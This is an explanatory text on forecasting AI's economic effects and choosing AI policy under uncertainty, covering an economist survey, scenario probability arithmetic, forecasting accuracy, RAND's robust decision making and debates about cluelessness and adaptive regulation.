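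These answers roughly indicate how likely economists would find Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which GDP at the start of 2030 is about a third higher than it would have been without AI. If growth without AI were 2% a year, this scenario would require average growth of nearly 8% a year over five years. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist gave only a 10% chance to growth above 5.5%.

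Differences in how much people use AI explain only part of this gap. In the extreme scenario, people use AI for 30% of all work (50% × 60%), while economists expect generative AI to assist with 24% of working hours by 2030 if progress is rapid. The two measures aren't identical, but they are close enough to suggest that the economists also expect each use to save less, or companies to invest less in response.

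Economists expect more people to leave the workforce but little extra unemployment, which counts only people looking for work. They forecast unemployment in 2050 of 5% overall and 6% in the rapid scenario. To estimate the jobs lost to AI, Karger and colleagues compared labor force participation in 2050 in the rapid scenario (55.0%) and the slow one (59.2%). The difference of 4.2 percentage points, applied to 270 million people, is about 11 million, which they round down to 10 million. They warn that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too.

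The medians also don't show some extreme possibilities. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full ranges for the rapid scenario and found about a 14% chance that labor force participation would be below 45% in 2050. At today's population, that would mean over 45 million fewer people in the workforce than now.

Extinction is even harder to see in the results. The instructions told respondents to enter −100% growth if they thought human economic activity would cease. One economist, who saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2050, entered −100% as the lower end of the range. Such an answer barely affects a group's median, so a median of 3.5% doesn't show that respondents considered the risk of extinction negligible.

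### How scenario probabilities and conditional forecasts combine

The overall chance of an outcome is the sum, over all the scenarios, of each scenario's probability times the chance of the outcome within it:

P(outcome) = P(slow) × P(outcome if slow) + P(moderate) × P(outcome if moderate) + P(rapid) × P(outcome if rapid)

The example below uses average growth above 4% in 2025–29 as the outcome. The scenario probabilities are the economists' averages. The chances of this outcome within each scenario are invented, though the one for the rapid scenario is close to what the median economist's range implies.

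| Scenario | Probability | Chance of growth above 4% | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 4% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 8% | 3.8% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 35% | 4.9% |
| Total | 100% | | 10.2% |

The rapid scenario has only a 14% probability but contributes almost half of the total chance of a boom, so a government that ignored it as unlikely would underestimate that chance by nearly half.

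Readers can also replace the probabilities with their own. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor answered equivalent questions in February 2026 with 3% for slow progress, 48% for moderate and 49% for rapid. Using those weights, and keeping the growth forecasts for each scenario the same, raises the chance of growth above 4% to 21%.

The formula also works for averages. The median economist expects growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. The average of these forecasts, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities, is 2.47%, close to the economists' overall forecast of 2.5%. Medians don't have to combine this way, but a large gap would have suggested that the answers were inconsistent.

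The scenarios must not overlap, and together they must cover every case. Suppose a recession has a 30% chance whatever happens with AI. An analyst uses three scenarios: an AI boom (40%), a treaty between the United States and China (30%) and a stall in AI progress (50%). The probabilities add up to 120% because a boom and a treaty could happen together. The formula then gives 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 36% instead of 30%, because it counts some futures twice.

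If the analyst instead has only two separate scenarios, with probabilities of 50% and 30%, the formula gives 24%. Rescaling the two probabilities to add up to 100% would bring the answer back to 30%, but this assumes that recessions are as likely in the missing 20% of cases as in the other 80%. If the missing cases are mostly wars, with an 80% chance of recession, the correct total is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 40%.

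Many respondents found it hard to keep their answers consistent. An overall forecast is an average of the forecasts for the three scenarios, so it must fall within their range. Karger and colleagues asked people who broke this rule to reconsider and left out the forecasts of those who didn't correct them. For growth, this left 64 of the 69 economists but only 261 of the 401 members of the public.

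### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about economics

Cunningham had argued that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mainly disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variance, or spread, of the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 into four parts.

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
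| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from individual economists' stated uncertainty rather than disagreement between them. Nearly all of the disagreement is about the effects of AI rather than its progress. For participation in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for 39.7% of the spread and disagreement about progress for 0.2%.

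Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary that attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI's capabilities. That figure is the sum of the last two rows, and most of it reflects individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen rather than disagreement among them.

The result contradicts Cunningham less than it seems. Economists disagree about AI progress, but they think it matters little for growth. Suppose one economist gives the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% and another gives it 20%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by 0.13 points. If both believed that rapid progress would bring growth of 20% a year, as in the most extreme growth models, their forecasts would differ by more than two points. In an invented example in the survey's appendix, two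 forecasters expect growth of 6% or 8% in the rapid scenario, and differences between scenarios account for 89% of the variance.

So the survey shows what divides these economists, who mostly expect modest effects, but not what divides them from people at AI companies who expect an explosion. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may leave out the most extreme views, and that respondents could imagine different AI systems when they read the word "rapid". In that case, some of their apparent disagreement about economics would be about AI. However, the written explanations suggest that most respondents imagined something similar.

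### Why detail makes a story more convincing

Under the conjunction rule, the probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one. For example, a scenario in which China steals an advanced AI system and an arms race follows can't be more likely than an arms race with or without a theft, because every future with both events includes an arms race. Adding a detail to a scenario therefore lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged.

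The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether forecasters follow this rule at a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, and published the results the following year. Their subjects were 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, so the less likely event received a probability more than three times as high. (These are geometric means, which prevent a few high answers from dominating.)

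They found the same pattern with other questions. Students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, but 3.1% to a California earthquake that caused such a flood.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability that both occur. Suppose an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a suspension half the time. The chance of both is 0.5%, but a forecaster who has just imagined the invasion may be drawn towards 50%. Karger and colleagues asked for the scenario's probability and the conditional forecast separately, which should make this mistake less likely.

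A weakness of the Istanbul experiment is that each forecaster saw only one version. The first group may not have thought of Poland, and the second group's higher figure may have been the more sensible one. But Tversky and Kahneman also showed both versions of a question to the same people. They asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second answer can't be right, but 58% chose it. The share fell to 29% when the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, so the apparent link between age and heart attacks caused much of the error.

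Estimates can therefore be too low when a bare question leads people to overlook possible causes, or too high when they are given a detailed story. One way to avoid both problems is to list several routes to an outcome and estimate the probability of each, but this can also inflate estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock found that experts who worked through scenarios raised the probability of one possibility after another until the total exceeded 100%. CXO Advisory, summarising the book, describes this as the danger of being open-minded.

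Suppose an expert gives three possible futures for a country probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. After she writes a detailed story about each, they seem 60%, 45% and 35% likely, which totals 140%. Dividing each by 1.4 gives 43%, 32% and 25%, which add up to 100%. But the least likely future has gained five percentage points without any new evidence.

In Tetlock's research, open-minded experts nevertheless forecast better and learned more from their mistakes. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that when events surprised these experts, they changed their views by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for experts who relied on one big idea. It makes sense to keep the scenarios and check the arithmetic. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes a forecasting project that trained some participants to do this in less than an hour a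 year. The training in scenario development included considering best and worst cases and making sure that the probabilities added up to 100%.

### Experiments on scenarios and decisions

Scenario planners usually claim to improve decisions, which requires a different test. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but Phadnis (2017) points out that the students rated their own decisions. His search found only two other experiments, also on students, and they reached opposite conclusions about whether scenarios make people more confident.

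Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues tested working professionals in three field experiments for *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions*, and found that considering several scenarios didn't make them more or less confident overall. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes what is probably the same research, and reports that executives often changed their choices dramatically, tending to prefer flexibility and long-term value. This is good evidence that scenarios affect decisions, but a flexible investment usually costs more, and nobody could know yet whether the extra cost would pay off.

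A business game avoids this problem because the researchers decide in advance which strategy will work. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players had to abandon a strategy that had once worked. Those who had analysed several scenarios were more likely to switch, though the effect depended on how well they had been doing. This lends some support to the claim Shell's planners made about their managers, but a player risks much less than an oil company does.

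### How well forecasters predicted 2025

Whether to assign probabilities to AI scenarios depends partly on how reliable those probabilities are. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress.

| | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
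| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

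The benchmark forecasts were mostly good, with hacking the main exception. Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were much worse. Revenue was nearly twice its median forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its median forecast. The starting figure for revenue was out of date, but Epoch AI estimates that even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

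Forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI stopped rating that risk.

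The forecasters were an unusual group, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Yet even they underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. Their mixed results fit what Karger and colleagues found among economists, since it seems easier to predict AI's capabilities than how people will use it.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

People who want probabilities argue that authors who leave them out hide what they believe and avoid being proved wrong. If a ministry publishes a scenario of mass unemployment without a probability, its officials can say they predicted it if unemployment rises, and that it was only a scenario if it doesn't.

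Sceptics reply that giving a number implies knowledge nobody has, since advanced AI has no precedents to supply a base rate. Convergence Analysis cites evidence that AI experts' answers depend on how a question is worded, and that forecasts in a 2019 tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance. Probabilities also can't help with events that nobody listed. Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011) gives the example of *The Economist*'s preview of 2011, which had no hint of that year's Arab revolutions or the tsunami in Japan.

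These are good reasons to distrust a figure like 14.0%, especially since the median economist gave 10% in one survey and 20% in another, but they are weaker reasons to give no figure at all. "Probably between 5% and 30%" is vague, but it is inconsistent with treating rapid progress as impossible or as the most likely case. If a precaution is worthwhile even at a probability of 5%, a government can adopt it without settling the exact number.

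Probabilities are also easier to defend for some parts of a scenario than for others. Forecasters can assign a probability to a broad claim about AI's abilities in 2030 and be scored on it later, and there is now some record of how well they do. A detailed story should rarely be given a single probability, because the number would be tiny and uninformative. Convergence Analysis recommends using scenarios to find the right questions to forecast. Writers could then draft the story first and attach probabilities to the few events that matter most.

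Short-term accuracy still can't settle whose view of the longer future is right. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 made short-term predictions about as accurately as people who expected it later. Some of the latter group may have predicted the same benchmark scores but believed that benchmarks reveal less about the abilities that matter.

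## Choosing a policy without probabilities: RAND's hundred-year study

Governments have to choose AI policies even while forecasters, economists and AI companies disagree about the probabilities. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) describe robust decision making, a method they developed at RAND for choices of this kind. Its users look for actions today that would turn out acceptably in a great many different futures, rather than trying to predict the long-term future.

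As an example, they asked what governments could do soon after 2000 so that the world would still be growing richer in 2100 without having ruined its air, water and soil.

### Searching for the futures in which a policy fails

The method works as a loop:

1. List the available policies, the facts nobody knows, and several ways of judging the result.
2. Use a computer model to calculate how each policy turns out in hundreds or thousands of futures.
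3. Pick a policy that seems to do well, and have the computer search for futures in which it does badly.
4. Change the policy to deal with those failures, and return to step 2.
5. When time or ideas run out, work out how likely the remaining failures would have to be before another policy became the better choice.

Lempert and colleagues adapted a simple model called Wonderland, which follows income, population and pollution in the rich countries (the North) and the rest (the South). The model has 43 adjustable inputs, such as the growth rate and the cost of cleaner technology. Pollution damages the environment only after it passes a threshold, and nobody in the model knows where the threshold is until the damage starts.

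They judged each policy by its regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best available policy. They used four measures of how well a policy does. All four track average yearly improvements in income and length of life, and two also include the environment. If the best policy would bring an improvement of 3% a year and the chosen one brings 2%, the regret is one percentage point. They estimated that this is roughly the difference between the twentieth century as a whole and a hundred years like the 1930s and 1940s.

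They first tried fixed policies, which speed up the yearly fall in pollution per unit of output by a set amount, whatever happens. Each of the 16 combinations they tested for North and South failed badly on at least one measure in many futures. Slight Speed-Up, which adds one percentage point in both regions, did too little when the economy grew much faster than technology became cleaner. Crash Effort, which adds two points in the North and four in the South, imposed needless costs when the problem would largely have been solved without it.

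Slight Speed-Up would have passed a test that used only a few scenarios. A group of environmentalists had published three families of scenarios, in which the world carries on much as before, breaks down, or changes its values. Lempert and colleagues recreated one scenario from each family in Wonderland, and Slight Speed-Up did well in all three on all four measures. But it failed when they made small changes to the assumptions behind the breakdown scenario. The three scenarios had similar rates of growth and technical progress, although they sound very different. Testing an AI policy against four or five scenarios carries the same risk, because the policy can pass in all of them and fail in slightly different futures.

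The next policies were adaptive, meaning they change in response to new information. Under No Increase, governments adjust their measures every year to make sure that cleaner technology keeps pace with economic growth from 2010. This did better than the fixed policies, but the computer found a future in which cleaning up costs the South about ten times as much as in the past. Governments insist on the target anyway and destroy the southern economy. The result is −7% a year, compared with 6% for the best policy, so the regret is 13 points. The sacrifice is also unnecessary, since the environment in that future could withstand nearly ten times the current pollution.

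Safety Valve has the same target, but governments relax it whenever the cost passes 1% of GDP. Lempert and colleagues tested it in 2,278 futures, and its regret exceeded two points in only 51 of them, or about 2%. As with Sytsma's simulations, this share isn't a probability.

The analysis uses probabilities only in its last step, to compare Safety Valve with the best alternative in the 51 bad futures, a policy with looser targets that governments enforce at any cost. That alternative is better overall only if each bad future is nearly ten times as likely as each of the other 2,227. At exactly ten times, the bad futures would have a combined probability of 510/(510 + 2,227), or about 19%. Safety Valve remains the better choice for someone who thinks the bad futures are clearly less likely than that.

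Lempert and colleagues then asked RAND experts to think of surprises that might defeat the policy. The experts suggested a leap in technology, a global epidemic, and future generations who live in virtual worlds and don't care about nature. With the leap in technology, the bad futures had to be only five times as likely as the others, which brings the 19% down to about 12%.

The figures mean little outside the Wonderland model, which has no schools, hospitals or research budgets. Lempert and colleagues present the study as a demonstration, not advice. The advantage of adaptive policies is easier to believe, because nobody choosing a fixed policy in 2003 could have known what cleaner technology would cost in 2050. But the computer could find only failures that the model could represent.

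### Four rules that disagree

Even after calculating every result, somebody has to decide what counts as doing well. Suppose a government is considering three AI policies. Under light rules, companies only have to report serious accidents. Under staged rules, the government hires inspectors now and requires licences once tests find dangerous abilities. Under the third policy, it requires licences immediately. The scores in the table are invented, and higher is better.

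| Invented scores | Slow progress | Steady progress | Very fast progress | Worst score | Largest regret | Scenarios scoring 6 or more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Staged rules | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4.7 |
| Licences now | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 3.7 |

- Worst-case choice picks the policy with the best worst score, which is licences now.
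- Least regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Staged rules lose at most 4 points to the best policy in any scenario, so they win.
- Satisficing sets a score that is good enough, here 6, and picks the policy that reaches it in the most scenarios. That is also staged rules. If a score of 3 were good enough, it would be licences now.
- Expected value with equal weights picks the highest average, which is light rules.

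Suppose someone proposes a fourth policy of scrapping the existing safety laws as well. It scores 12 if progress is slow, 1 if it is steady and −10 if it is very fast. None of the four decision rules would select it. But it raises the best score under slow progress from 10 to 12, so every other policy's regret in that scenario rises by two points. The largest regret for staged rules rises from 4 to 6, while the largest for light rules stays at 5 because it comes from the very fast scenario. Light rules become the least-regret choice, so a lobbyist who wanted them could get them by proposing a more reckless policy.

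This trick doesn't affect the other three rules, but equal weighting has a similar weakness. Suppose an analyst splits very fast progress into two scenarios, one with a single leading company and one with several, and the scores are the same in both. The average for light rules falls to 3.75 while staged rules and licences tie at 4, so the government would drop light rules even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

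To apply the last step of RAND's method, let p be the probability of very fast progress, and split the remaining probability equally between the other two scenarios. The expected scores are then 7.5(1 − p) for light rules, 6 − 4p for staged rules and 3 + 2p for licences now. Light rules are best if p is below 43%, staged rules between 43% and 50%, and licences now above 50%. Ministers who would never agree on a value for p might still agree that it is below 43%.

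### Is robustness a rival to expected value?

The philosopher John Broome advises governments facing climate change to make their best guess at the probabilities and maximise expected value. As Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) explain in *Tough enough?*, RAND's analysts worry that a policy that is best according to one guess may be disastrous according to others that fit the evidence equally well. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, therefore propose "robust satisficing" as an alternative standard of rational choice. The decision-maker decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

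Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that satisficing implicitly brings probabilities back. To say that a policy is good enough in "most" futures, we have to count the futures or measure how much of the range of possibilities they cover, and counting them equally is much like giving them equal probabilities. If every score of 6 or more in the table becomes a 1 and every lower score a 0, the averages are 1/3 for light rules, 2/3 for staged rules and 0 for licences now. Satisficing therefore gives the same ranking as expected value with equal weights and these much cruder scores.

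The best reply is that robustness can be measured across probability estimates instead of futures. If the evidence supports a range of estimates and no single one is correct, measuring how much of that range favours a policy doesn't assign a probability to anything, because there is no correct estimate to be uncertain about. Mogensen and Thorstad think this may work, but they admit that it fails when the analyst is counting futures, since exactly one future will happen. The reply therefore doesn't apply to RAND's study, which counted futures.

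Lempert and colleagues also looked beyond the count and asked how far the weights would have to move before their recommendation changed. They describe this as consistent with standard probability theory but opposite to the usual practice. Used this way, robustness is a method of applying expected value when people can't agree on the probabilities beforehand. It conflicts with expected value only if someone insists on the robust policy after accepting probabilities that favour another one.

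It could also be a practical habit that tends to produce good decisions, rather than a definition of a good decision. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* raises the question of which reading is right. Supporting the practical reading would take a track record, but as Mogensen and Thorstad point out, nobody has yet seen the long-run results of a policy chosen by these methods.

They do borrow a separate argument for settling for "good enough" from voting theory. They treat each reasonable probability estimate as a voter. If 60% of the voters prefer some mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer a tax alone, the mixture wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of the mixture, its supporters may split 30–30, and the tax wins. Approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, avoids this problem. It corresponds to satisficing with a fixed threshold.

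The same argument counts against regret, which RAND used, because a policy's regret depends on which other policies are on the list. Mogensen and Thorstad add that an outcome can be catastrophic even if nothing could have prevented it. In the RAND future that is Safety Valve's worst case, even the best policy produces a decline of 2% a year, though its regret is zero by definition.

But a fixed threshold has the opposite fault. In the table, no policy reaches 6 if progress is very fast, so satisficing treats scores of 0, 2 and 5 as equally bad, while regret distinguishes between them. A government worried about catastrophe could use two thresholds, one for an acceptable result and a lower one for a disaster it wants to avoid above all.

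### Effects that nobody can foresee

All these rules assume that somebody can score the policies. The philosopher James Lenman argued that people have almost no idea what their actions will lead to in the long run. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, he reasoned that many actions affect which people are born, directly or through a chain of other events. Those people's lives have enormous effects that nobody can trace, so the foreseeable effects are a tiny part of the total.

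In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes when some of them conceive a child, and therefore which child they have. Greaves rejects the hope that such effects cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each worth +1 or −1, their total will typically be about 100 away from zero, and this distance grows with the number of effects.

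She replies to Lenman that the effects cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which leaving her there does. The two stories should get equal probabilities, so together they add nothing to the expected value of helping, and the decision depends on the foreseeable benefit.

Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which requires people to give possibilities equal probabilities when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can produce contradictory probabilities. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf, the chance that it is red could be one half if the options are red and not red, or one tenth if the options are ten colours. The analyst who split the very fast scenario in two ran into the same problem. Greaves replies that the principle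 needs limits, but that medical researchers could hardly interpret a drug trial without some version of it. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) makes both points more strongly, conceding that nobody can defend the principle independently but arguing that practical reasoning would collapse without it.

*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a later essay with the same title as Lenman's, argues instead that a moral theory can be right about what matters even if people can't tell how to achieve it. That may be enough to defend the theory, but it doesn't help anyone choose a policy.

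Greaves thinks a harder problem remains, which she calls complex cluelessness. It arises when people have reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Charities that hand out mosquito nets save children's lives, but they also change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Licensing AI could be another case. It might keep dangerous systems off the market, or it might move their development to a country with weaker rules. These two possibilities aren't symmetrical, so nothing justifies giving them equal probabilities.

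A range of probabilities can describe this state of mind better than a single one. Suppose ministers can say only that p is between 20% and 60%. Each of the three AI policies is best somewhere in that range, so a permissive rule that Greaves considers lets them choose any of the three. Ministers who are clueless about which policy is best can still rule out scrapping the safety laws, because doing so has a lower expected score than light rules whatever the value of p.

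A sceptic would say that there is no special problem, because a rational person settles on some probability, however uncomfortably, and then maximises expected value as usual. Greaves accepts that this may be right. This approach lets an individual decide, but two ministers with the same evidence could settle on 40% and 55% and reach opposite conclusions, and neither could show that the other had made a mistake.

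### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that the problem is worse than this, because people can't conceive of many of the futures that matter. He adds that they can't trust their overall sense that a strategy is good, since it may not reflect factors they have never considered. He concludes that someone who cares equally about all consequences, however distant, should suspend judgement about which strategy is better.

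The strongest objection is a request for evidence that overlooked factors turn good actions into bad ones. *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip you're aware of?*, a question put to DiGiovanni on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks for a case in which people were confident that something was good, then learned of a new consideration and became confident that it was bad. One candidate is early campaigning about the dangers of advanced AI, but the questioner suspects that most campaigners already knew their work might do harm. The questioner also asks whether the record of earlier movements to shape powerful technologies could substitute for knowing the particular surprises ahead.

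A record of that sort would help with the next ten or twenty years, but much less with the next million, because there are no completed cases to learn from. A lack of clear reversals is also weak evidence of safety when people have rarely been confident about long-run effects.

DiGiovanni's conclusion also applies to a very demanding aim. A health ministry that wants to reduce deaths over the next decade doesn't have to compare all the consequences of its policy until the end of time, but then it can't claim that it has compared them all.

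### Policies that can change course

Even when the list of outcomes is incomplete, a government can prefer steps it can undo, watch for signs of trouble, and decide in advance what would make it change course.

A reversible step is useful even if no one knows what might go wrong. A government that requires companies to register large data centres can easily drop the requirement later, whether or not its advisers foresaw the reason for dropping it.

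Warning signs can also be general, as a thermometer detects a fever whatever the disease. A regulator could count the incidents that none of its risk assessments had mentioned. If that number rises, the assessments are becoming a less reliable guide, even if nobody yet knows why. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that current rules overlook risks that are hard to foresee, and cites the European Union's AI Act, which defines systemic risk by effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable". The paper recommends that regulators have the resources to act early and scale up as needed, respond quickly to changing conditions, and set risk thresholds suited to systems whose behaviour is hard to predict.

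Governments can agree in advance which warning signs will change a policy. Under Safety Valve, for example, they relax the target when costs reach a set limit. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) suggests such a mechanism for limiting the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. An AI policy could have conditions for both tightening and loosening the rules, with licensing starting when systems pass a test of dangerous abilities and ending if several years go by without serious incidents. Writing the conditions into law beforehand would make it harder for either side to change them later, which was the main doubt about Buterin's list of alarming events. But the law also needs a way to drop the conditions, because No Increase did its worst damage when governments kept to a target that no longer made sense.

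### When waiting can't be undone

The main objection to adaptive policies is that the warning may come too late. Lempert and colleagues also acknowledge that politicians can pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices. In Safety Valve's worst case, governments relax the target because it costs too much, pollution grows, and waves of epidemics devastate the South. A stricter policy that keeps its target whatever the cost does better in that future because, although it devastates the southern economy, it keeps pollution below the threshold and avoids the epidemics.

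The faster AI improves, the earlier a warning has to come. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 800 hours and that a licensing system takes a year to set up. If time horizons double every four months, they double three times in that year, so the government has to start at 100 hours. If they double every two months, they double six times, and it has to start at 12.5 hours, roughly what METR measured in February 2026. A condition based only on the level of AI's abilities, and not on how fast they are growing, could therefore take effect long after it was needed. This is also why staged rules score only 2 in the very fast scenario.

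Some losses are permanent however good the monitoring is. Extinction ends Ord's value curve, and no later policy can add to it. On a smaller scale, nobody can recall an AI model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

The strictest policy is not always the most cautious, because delay can also cause permanent losses. If licences delay a cancer drug by three years, some patients will die in the meantime. Shell's planners measured the regret of preparing too soon for the same reason. A government therefore has to compare how bad each mistake would be, how likely it is, and how much of it could be put right afterwards. Parliament can repeal an unnecessary licensing law within months, although some companies may have closed or moved abroad by then. But once a dangerous model is in circulation, even a law passed that quickly can only limit the damage.
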